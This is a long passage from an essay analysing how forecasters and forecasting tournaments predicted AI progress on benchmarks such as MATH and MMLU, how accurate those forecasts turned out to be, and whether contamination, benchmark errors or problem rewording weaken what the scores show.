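The crowd raised its starting points to the new records but expected almost exactly the same yearly gain as before, even though MATH scores had risen nearly four times as fast as it predicted over the previous year and MMLU scores more than twice as fast. Steinhardt raised both his starting point and his expected gain, and the higher gain explains most of the difference between his MMLU forecast and the crowd's.

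### How Steinhardt reached 73% and 82%

Steinhardt published his reasoning along with his numbers. For MATH he and his research group estimated the likely score in several ways:

- **The trend.** The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the MATH paper, which would give 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a huge first gain, so he guessed that it would continue at 60% of that pace, which gives 71%.
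- **Known ways to improve.** The group listed changes that might help, such as a better method than majority voting, more training on mathematical text and better prompts. If a large organization tried, Steinhardt thought a gain of 21 points was about as likely to be exceeded as not, which also gives 71%.
- **Minerva's mistakes.** The group estimated that about 30% of its errors were slips in calculation. Fixing them would add about 15 points and would probably be fairly easy.
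- **No progress.** From the rate at which record-setting papers had appeared, he put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

He combined these estimates into a median of 71%, considering that he had underestimated progress before. He then raised it to 73% because Metaculus users forecast 74%. This moved his median slightly further from the result, which would have been at about the 47th percentile of his original forecast.

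For MMLU he started from the 74.2% that Chinchilla and Minerva could reach together. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and at three quarters of that pace they would gain another 10.8 points in a year, reaching 85%. Adding up likely improvements one by one gave only 79.2%. He leaned toward 83%, then lowered it a little because there was an 18% chance that nobody would publish a new record-setting language model.

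None of this required inside knowledge, and much of it is arithmetic on published scores. But forecasting was also easier than it had been in August 2021. By July 2022 MATH had two record scores instead of one, and the Minerva paper had shown how often the model found a correct solution that voting then missed. Steinhardt notes that two good forecasts are a small sample.

Forecasts made that July for later years were less accurate. Metaculus users expected a MATH score of 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025. Barnett's question had already resolved at 94.8% by the start of 2025, with less than half as many wrong answers as the 2025 forecast implied. Measured in log-odds, the improvement over Minerva's score was already about 1.5 times what Metaculus users had predicted for June. Their forecast was too low, as the Hypermind participants' had been in 2021, but by much less.

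### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, according to its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, so it began before Minerva appeared and ended after. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged those groups for another debate, after which everyone submitted a final forecast. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

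In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, and Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to their failure to anticipate Minerva, though he says some may have run out of time. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts, perhaps only because more of them had heard about Minerva before the first stage closed.

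The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably by the final stage. One participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress again. The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%.

Steinhardt could not grade these forecasts in 2023 because the deadline was still a year away. In August he instead compared them with the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024, which was made with an extra year of results. By that comparison, the final XPT forecasts still looked too low, the superforecasters' more so than the experts'. If the two sets of forecasts had agreed, Metaculus users would have seen about a 5% chance of a score above the XPT groups' 95th percentiles. They gave a 25% chance on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and 15% and 30% chances of one above the experts'.

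#### The 2025 scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the first 38 questions turned out. Four were about results on AI tests: the three already mentioned and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
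| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would be very unlikely. If so, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 79th percentile of the experts'. Most of the benchmark results would then be inside the forecasters' 90% intervals, unlike the Hypermind misses of 2022.

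Steinhardt says the nearest benchmark questions were about 2024, but a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) says participants predicted the best scores by June 2025. The experts' MATH forecasts fit a 2024 deadline better. They gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%, and the record was already 94.8% at the start of 2025. If the deadline had been in 2025, the probability they gave the actual result should therefore have been near 5% instead of 21.4%. Averaging individual experts' answers could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

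For a well-calibrated forecaster, each of these probabilities is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the average should be around 50%. The superforecasters' average was 9.7%. If the four outcomes were independent, an average that low would occur about once in a thousand times, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. The outcomes are far from independent, because better language models improve all four. If they were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The actual chances are somewhere in between, so bad luck might explain the experts' record but is unlikely to explain the superforecasters'.

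### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems, each worth seven points. Forecasters made predictions about it because it is much harder than most problems in MATH and takes place on a known date.

Before Minerva, Lifland's median date for an AI system winning gold was 2047. The MATH miss led him to move it to 2033 by mid-2022, but a system won gold in 2025, eight years before his new date.

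In a public exchange that began in late 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Several months later, the XPT experts ended up close to Christiano's figure, although Minerva's result was available to them and not to him. The superforecasters, who also had that result, gave only 2.3%.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. With a more typical mix of easy and hard problems, the same models might have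 missed gold by a few points.

Because a medal is all-or-nothing, luck in the choice of problems can change the year an AI system first wins one, and so how accurate the forecasts look. Less favorable problems in 2025 could hardly have delayed the medal by more than a year, since several AI systems had perfect scores of 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, as Cotra noted in a review of her own predictions (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). With that delay, Lifland's 2033 forecast would have been seven years too late instead of eight, but the XPT's low probabilities for 2025 would have looked sensible.

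By then, people making public bets had moved on to whether AI could do research. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts by researchers, executives and commentators, includes a bet between the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. Besiroglu bet, at 3:1 odds in his favor, that within five years AI could write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, for at most $100,000 each. In January 2026 Cotra gave only about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue that year. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Only the writing was still in doubt, and she considered her prediction beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

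### Do forecasters always expect too little?

Forecasters in the XPT underestimated progress on language model benchmarks, but they overestimated progress in climate technology in the same tournament. This suggests that the benchmark misses were not simply due to a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

| Climate question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
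|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60, larger errors than any on the AI benchmarks. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from general optimism about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

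#### Earlier forecasts about AI

The record on AI as a whole is also mixed. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) analyzed 64 questions and found "weak evidence" that Metaculus users had expected more AI progress than occurred. He used the forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that late news would not make them look more accurate.

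In 41 of the questions, users gave the probability that some development would happen by a certain date. Their answers implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. Dillon calculated that, if the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The questions probably weren't independent, since a good or bad year for AI affects many of them at once. Most also ran for only a few months, so they are weak evidence about what users expected several years ahead.

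Another 16 questions had numeric answers. Eight results indicated faster progress than forecast and eight slower, so there was no bias in either direction. But these users, like the Hypermind participants, were much too confident. Only two of the 16 results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where eight would be expected. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions were again assumed to be independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%.

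Some results fell short of forecasts because nobody had tried to improve a score, or because a system had met the technical requirements but its developers had not submitted it to a journal as the question required. For a similar reason, the published MATH record did not improve until Minerva.

A smaller review, *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far* (Hobbhahn, 2022), was more favorable. It found that Metaculus users' forecasts from around the beginning of 2021 were decently accurate overall, across 22 questions on computing power, paper counts, benchmark records and economic indicators.

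#### Benchmarks compared with everything else

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored 69 forecasts from a tournament with cash prizes that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Forecasts of economic measures, such as technology companies' market values, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

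An underestimate in Prieto's data can be much smaller than the ones on MATH and MMLU. For example, one question asked about COCO, a test of how well a system finds objects in pictures. Metaculus users expected the best score in June 2021 to be 57.4, with half their probability between 57.3 and 57.6, which was almost no change from the existing record. A new paper then raised the record to 58.7. The error was only 1.3 points, but the result was at the 97th percentile of their forecast because they had given so little probability to another improvement.

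Prieto's results suggest that benchmarks were improving faster than people expected while other signs of progress were not. He is wary of this conclusion because one measure of computing power came from a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

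In the XPT, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a simple program that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Trend lines work best under those conditions, which MATH in 2021 did not meet.

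### Forecasts for 2025

By late 2024, many people who followed AI had been surprised several times. AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI analyzed the answers. The last column below shows the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. Gains are measured in log-odds for percentage scores, and for RE-Bench in points on its own scale, where 1 is the performance of human experts.

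| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
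| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |

The comparable ratios for the first year of the Hypermind contest were 3.9 on MATH and 2.3 on MMLU, so the later forecasts were much better. Their errors also went in both directions. Participants who were too high on SWE-bench Verified had argued that companies work hard to improve their scores on it and that scores rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Some who were too low on Cybench had expected companies not to report high scores, for fear of drawing attention to their models' hacking ability.

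The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the result because some participants already knew how well OpenAI's o3 model had done. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered in the weeks before the announcement. People who answered later gave much higher numbers. The earlier group had underestimated a full year of progress, much as the Hypermind participants did with Minerva.

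The survey's participants were not typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so their accuracy may show only that people who expect fast progress forecast well when progress is fast. But within the survey, participants who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

The same people made larger errors on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to triple at most, which would have given only about $19 billion even from the correct figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology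 as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. The pattern Prieto described, in which forecasters underestimated benchmark results and overestimated economic effects, partly reversed in this survey.

#### People who expected too much

Prominent individuals have often predicted too much progress instead. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions it checked about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the highest score listed was 37.2%.

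The collection is a convenience sample, and it notes that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Contests and surveys avoid some of this bias because all participants answer the same questions, including those with no striking prediction to make. In these contests and surveys, forecasts of language benchmark results have been too low more often than too high, but the shortfalls have been smaller since 2022.

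### Scores and predictions in 2026

Some of the newest results come from ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters gave the earliest date here, although they had been the slowest to expect progress on MATH.

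All three dates may have been too late. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute had extended the trend in a straight line and predicted parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. That prediction was closer than any of the three groups' forecasts.

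Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. In *Not So Fast*, it objects to the human scores the institute used for comparison and says language models have not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though that sample is small. Metaculus's professional forecasters also beat teams of AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The latest comparison covered the second quarter of 2025, which is old evidence about systems that improve this quickly, but the professionals still led the site's running leaderboard in May 2026.

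Cotra's review of her own forecasts covers a wider range of abilities. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. By August 13 she judged that:

- In mathematics, AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and the research-paper prediction had fallen in spirit.
- In game playing, it had finished two Pokémon games about as well as a ten-year-old would, but it was still well short of a top player at the harder game *Slay the Spire 2*.
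- In game design, it could probably make a simple two-hour story game, but not a very good ten-hour one.
- In video, it had managed neither a coherent four-minute film nor one fit for a festival, though both seemed possible by December.
- In logistics, it was unclear whether it could organize a child's birthday party, and it was far from organizing a wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count is consistent with this. Her probabilities add up to five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes are spread evenly over the year. She counted about four, if the mathematics paper and the story game are included. With ten tasks and several doubtful judgments about which ones succeeded, a difference of one could easily be chance.

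Cotra had also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier for AI than most work. However, several people whose judgment she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too high. She had one of the best forecasting records available, having finished third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. Her prediction of how long a software task AI could complete half the time failed much sooner than her other forecasts. By early March, it already looked too low for the whole year.

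## Did the scores mean what forecasters would have taken them to mean?

In August 2021, Steinhardt wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of MATH and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. Minerva passed the first mark within a year, and OpenAI's o1 had passed the second by September 2024. Steinhardt did not list the abilities he expected such systems to have, but the MATH paper suggests what they were. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Steinhardt, wanted to measure whether a model could analyze a problem, choose useful techniques from many and combine them. They contrasted this with "plug-and-chug" calculation, which only requires putting numbers into a familiar method.

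If models got these scores from routine exercises or memorized answers, the 2022 surprise is weaker evidence about AI than it seemed.

### How hard MATH was

Matthew Barnett, whose bet on AI progress partly depended on MATH, read through the problems only after Minerva's result. He found many plug-and-chug exercises and decided he had learned more about the test than about language models.

In one MATH problem, a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 passes through (5, 10), and the solver must find where it crosses the y-axis. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the line is y = 4x + b, and 10 = 20 + b gives b = −10. This is a standard school exercise, but its difficulty rating is level 4 out of 5. The levels are relative to other problems in the same subject, so a level 4 algebra problem can be much easier than a level 4 precalculus problem.

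The test set contains more hard problems than easy ones, by its own labels:

| Level | Test problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 437 | 9% |
| 2 | 894 | 18% |
| 3 | 1,131 | 23% |
| 4 | 1,214 | 24% |
| 5 | 1,324 | 26% |

Levels 1 to 3 make up 49% of the test, so a model could score 50% while solving almost nothing harder. To score 80%, a model would have to solve about a quarter of the level 5 problems, even if it got every easier problem right. A model that scored 94.8%, the best score by the start of 2025, must have solved at least 80% of level 5. Barnett's objection therefore applies much more to Minerva's score than to later ones.

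Minerva's results by subject also support him. The figures below, for one attempt per problem, come from *Galactica* (2022), a paper about a science model from Meta.

| Subject | Share of test | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 17% | 55.0% |
| Algebra | 24% | 51.3% |
| Counting and probability | 9% | 28.0% |
| Geometry | 10% | 26.8% |
| Number theory | 11% | 21.2% |
| Precalculus | 11% | 18.0% |
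| Intermediate algebra | 18% | 13.7% |

About 65% of Minerva's right answers were in the easy subjects, prealgebra and algebra, which make up 41% of the test. Minerva would have beaten the forecast even without them, because its score in its worst subject, 13.7%, was higher than the 12.7% that forecasters expected from the best system on the whole test.

MATH also looks easy next to later benchmarks. *Omni-MATH* (2024) rates olympiad-style problems on a ten-step difficulty scale, and MATH falls at about the second step. People still found MATH hard, as the student who scored 40% shows.

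All this is reason to infer less from Minerva's 50%, which took less problem-solving ability to reach than the phrase "competition mathematics" suggests. The forecast was still just as inaccurate. The problems were public, and anyone who read a few dozen could have noticed that many were routine.

### Minerva's memory

MATH's problems come from competitions that people have discussed online for decades, so a model may have seen some of the answers during training. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 62-billion-parameter Minerva in three ways:

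- They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's attempts agreed most and searched its mathematical web pages for similar text. None of the 250 closest passages contained one of the problems.
- They changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved. Its accuracy showed no clear bias toward the original versions.
- They compared its solutions with the reference solutions. Only 160 of the 5,000 test problems had a correct attempt that closely matched the reference, and these tended to be short. Leaving out similar solutions did not much change the score with majority voting.

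The second check is stronger evidence than its size suggests, because choosing problems that the model had already solved should have slightly favored the originals, yet they showed no advantage. But 20 problems can reveal only a large effect. The search covered the web pages but not PaLM's training text, and the model that set the record was almost nine times as large as the one in these checks. Memorization could have added a few points to Minerva's score, but it probably doesn't explain most of the 43-point rise, so on this evidence the result is still nearly as surprising.

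#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One MATH problem asks how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. Four of the 226 integers in that range are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva instead cubed 25 and 250, did a meaningless calculation with the results that happened to give four, and answered 222.

To see how common this was, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 from each level. They estimated that 8% of its right answers came from wrong or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5% at level 1 and 30% at level 5, though the level 5 figure is based on at most 20 solutions. If 8% also held for the record-setting result, Minerva would have properly solved about 46% of MATH instead of 50.3%. That makes the result slightly less surprising, and the correction matters most for the hardest problems,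 which best fit what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure.

Some correct solutions are harder to judge. One problem is to count the ways Mary can put six identical basil plants on three window sills. The usual shortcut is to line up the plants and two dividers in a row of eight places, which gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 ways to place the dividers. Minerva's solution started with the right formula, but the justification was an expansion of (x + y)⁸ with no explanation of how it applied. The model may have memorized that this formula suits this kind of problem. Students often do the same, and choosing the formula is part of the skill that MATH was meant to test.

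### Leaked problems in later models

The 2023 record raises similar doubts. Lightman and colleagues tried to remove MATH problems from their additional training text, but their search for matching text could miss reworded copies. They saw no clear signs of memorization in the solutions they read. Their reward model regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the main model solved in only a few percent of attempts. If the main model had memorized those answers, it should have given them more often.

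The evidence of leakage is much stronger for some later models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a widely used sample of the test set. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model correctly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time. Given the first 40%, it did so 39.2% of the time. Nobody could guess the rest of so many problems, so the model must have seen many of them before.

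*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 26% to 71% for four other small models. The comparison model, Pythia-1.4B, scored about 15%, so a moderate score is only weak evidence of contamination. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) discusses how tests that show a model part of a problem can produce both false positives and false negatives.

These findings are a reason to distrust high MATH scores from small models released since about 2024. They should not change what we infer from the 2022 scores, because they concern different models, trained after MATH had become a standard target.

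### What happens when the problems change

If a model has memorized a problem, changing the problem should lower its accuracy. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 level 5 problems in two ways. One version changed numbers or other details but kept the solution method. The other looked almost the same as the original but required a different, harder method.

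| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

When the method stayed the same, these models lost at most about six points, and o1-mini lost nothing. MetaMath-13B fell the most of all 18 models, from 21.2% to 7.5%. It fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems taken from MATH's training set, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set. It had memorized problems it was allowed to train on, which did not help it on the official test, so a drop like this need not discredit a test score.

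The larger drops in the last column are harder to interpret, because the new problems are more difficult as well as unfamiliar. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the solver must find the chance that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the new version, the three are put in order and the second must sit directly between the first and third, so the chance is a third as large, 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts, and in some of the others it ignored the order and answered 1/12. From 20 of o1-mini's errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that about 40% came from applying remembered methods or assumptions that no longer fit.

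That is a real limit on the ability Steinhardt probably had in mind, since selecting a technique includes noticing when it does not apply. High MATH scores up to early 2025 are therefore weaker evidence of that ability. But 78.5% on harder, unfamiliar versions of level 5 problems is far higher than the 2021 forecasters expected on ordinary MATH problems by 2025.

An earlier study, *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024), found a much larger effect when it turned MATH problems into templates whose numbers can change. According to Huang and colleagues, the models it tested, of which GPT-4 was the best, lost 58% to 80% of their original accuracy. A loss that large would have cut Minerva's 50.3% to between 10% and 21%, which might not have surprised forecasters. But Huang and colleagues found no loss close to that size in most of the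 models they tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, and neither did Google in its check of 20 altered problems. The 2024 result is therefore some reason for caution about Minerva's score, but weak evidence of how much it was inflated.

#### Newer models

Rewording problems barely changes the scores of the best recent models. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) took 130 competition problems, half of them from MATH, and changed the story and variable names but kept the numbers and answers. For example, a problem about dog walkers became one about book collectors. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, equivalent to one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 0.2 points. The largest drop was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is a gentle test, because a model could still recognize a problem from its numbers.

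*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the text of competition problems, for example by changing the direction in which it ran. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Gemini solved 99% of one set of problems when the text wound back and forth across the page, but 65% when it wound up and down. A drop like that may come from trouble reading the text, so it is poor evidence that a model memorized the problems.

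*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deleted the question from each problem and left only the description, and GPT-4o still gave the expected answer 36.6% of the time. The researchers suspected memorization, but the question is often easy to guess. Most people would work out how many apples are left if told that a cafeteria has 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more.

### Errors in the MMLU answer key

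A different problem with MMLU is that some of its questions are flawed. In 2024, a team led by Aryo Gema rechecked 5,700 of them by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, two correct options or an unclear question. More than half of the virology questions they checked had errors.

Such errors matter mostly near the top of the scale. If a model matched the key on flawed questions only by luck, one time in four, and answered every other question correctly, it would score 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.25 = 95.1%. At a score of 92%, about five of the eight missing points would come from flawed questions, so small differences between today's best models on MMLU mean very little.

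On the same assumption, Chinchilla's 67.5% corresponds to 70.5% on the sound questions, and GPT-4's 86.4% to 90.7%. The gain between them rises from 1.12 to 1.41 in log-odds. Correcting the 2021 forecasts in the same way makes progress in the second year 4.9 times as fast as predicted, instead of 4.2 times. Allowing for the errors should therefore make the surprise slightly larger. Memorization could make it smaller, because students copied MMLU's questions from free websites, where the models may have seen them in training. The studies of altered problems above were about mathematics, so they don't settle this for MMLU as a whole.

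Newer benchmarks also contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's research-level problems, but an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### From competition answers to research

Minerva did moderately well on tests other than MATH, which would be unlikely if it had only learned the habits of one test. The 540-billion-parameter version scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, and the 62-billion-parameter version scored 57%, the national average in 2021. On 272 problems from MIT undergraduate courses, mostly in science, the larger model scored 30.8% with majority voting, about twice what OpenAI's davinci-002 scored with one attempt. These results support taking the MATH score seriously, but as a sign of the ability of a decent school student rather than an olympiad contestant.

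GPT-4, the next model, had the same limits. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), it received the top mark on 70% of questions like those in MATH but did poorly on graduate-level and olympiad-level proofs. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that high MATH scores were little evidence of ability in harder mathematics.

Two years later that conclusion looked much weaker. Epoch AI found that public models solved more than 95% of competition problems rated up to 5 on a 10-point difficulty scale, and that GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 or 7. Models were still worse at writing proofs than at finding final answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-5 earned 59.0% of the marks on a basic set of olympiad-style proofs, and that every model except Google's Gemini earned less than 25% on an advanced set. The version of Gemini that had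 won Olympiad gold scored 89.0% on the basic set.

*Gödel Test* (2025) then tested GPT-5 on research problems by giving it five simple conjectures that had no published proof. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to three, one of which showed that the researchers' conjecture was false and proved a different result. It failed on the other two, which required combining ideas from different proofs. Less than a year later, the computer-checked research results that Cotra counted in her review showed that models no longer always failed when they had to combine ideas.

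AI went from solving half the problems on a school-competition test to producing new mathematical results in about four years. This is the best reason to draw a larger conclusion from the 2022 result. Someone who dismissed Minerva's score because MATH was easy would have wrongly expected progress to slow on harder problems. Minerva could not produce new results itself, and researchers needed new training methods and much better models to get there. But the rapid rise on MATH turned out to be an early sign of rapid progress in mathematics generally.

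### Work without an answer key

A program can tell whether a MATH answer or a formal proof is correct, which isn't possible for most work, such as writing a business plan or making a film. When a program can check the results, developers can generate many attempts and keep the good ones, as Lightman and colleagues did when they trained their model on its own correct solutions.

Mistakes are harder to catch when people have to do the checking. GPT-5's two failed proofs in *Gödel Test* at first looked plausible and even convincing to the researchers, who knew the subject well. Requiring a computer-checked proof removes this danger in mathematics, but few other fields have an equivalent.

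Cotra's predictions for 2026 suggest that the difference is still large. AI did much better at research mathematics than at organizing a wedding, which requires no advanced knowledge but takes months of decisions, depends on other people and has no agreed way to be graded. Ten tasks are weak evidence, but she preferred tasks that were easy to specify, which probably makes AI look better than it would across ordinary work.

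This gap should make MATH scores weaker evidence about transformative AI, which would have to do a great deal of work that no program can grade. It barely weakens them as evidence about other work with checkable results, such as much of programming.

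## How far did people move their timelines?

Only a few people published their timelines both before and after the 2022 results and explained the difference. The benchmark results alone seem to have shortened their timelines to transformative AI by anywhere from a year or two to a decade. Several made larger changes later, mostly for other reasons.

### From 2060 to 2050

Lifland is the clearest case because he named MATH as a cause. In 2021 his views were close to Karnofsky's: a little over 10% for transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In July 2022 he raised the 2036 figure to about 20% and moved his median to about 2050. His next recorded revision came a year and a half later, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of forecasts by AI Futures Project, where he now works.

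The MATH result made him a little less doubtful that ever larger language models would lead to general intelligence. It also made him trust his own skepticism less, because he had been wrong about MATH. But he told a reader that the change came partly from Kokotajlo's work and from rethinking his resistance to short timelines, so the benchmarks explain only some of the ten-year shift.

Lifland adjusted his timeline by intuition, according to how surprising a result felt, and called his method "very brittle" for that reason. He had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked or what would convince him that they were within reach, and he thought very few people had a good one.

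One reader suggested that, since the forecasts had all been wrong in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Lifland didn't want to rely too heavily on so few results. He cited Dillon's analysis, in which Metaculus users had, if anything, expected too much progress. He said MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question in that analysis, but not by enough to outweigh it.

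### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022, less than three months before Minerva, a user of the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The same user urged leaders of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the claim strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by a deadline:

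- A model scores above 80% on every one of MMLU's 57 subjects.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first try.
- An AI system wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or with $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices.
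- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2030. To expect a profit, Barnett and Besiroglu needed more than a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet, but only more than 25% for the 2030 bet. Barnett said from the start that he would probably lose the later one.

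The bet was a poor measure of disagreement about timelines. Readers pointed out that someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can sensibly refuse an even bet, and that money is worth little to people who expect a catastrophe before they can spend it. Barnett also saw a "huge gap" between AI doing well on benchmarks and having a large economic effect, so he could lose the bet without abandoning his long timeline.

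#### Barnett's reaction to Minerva

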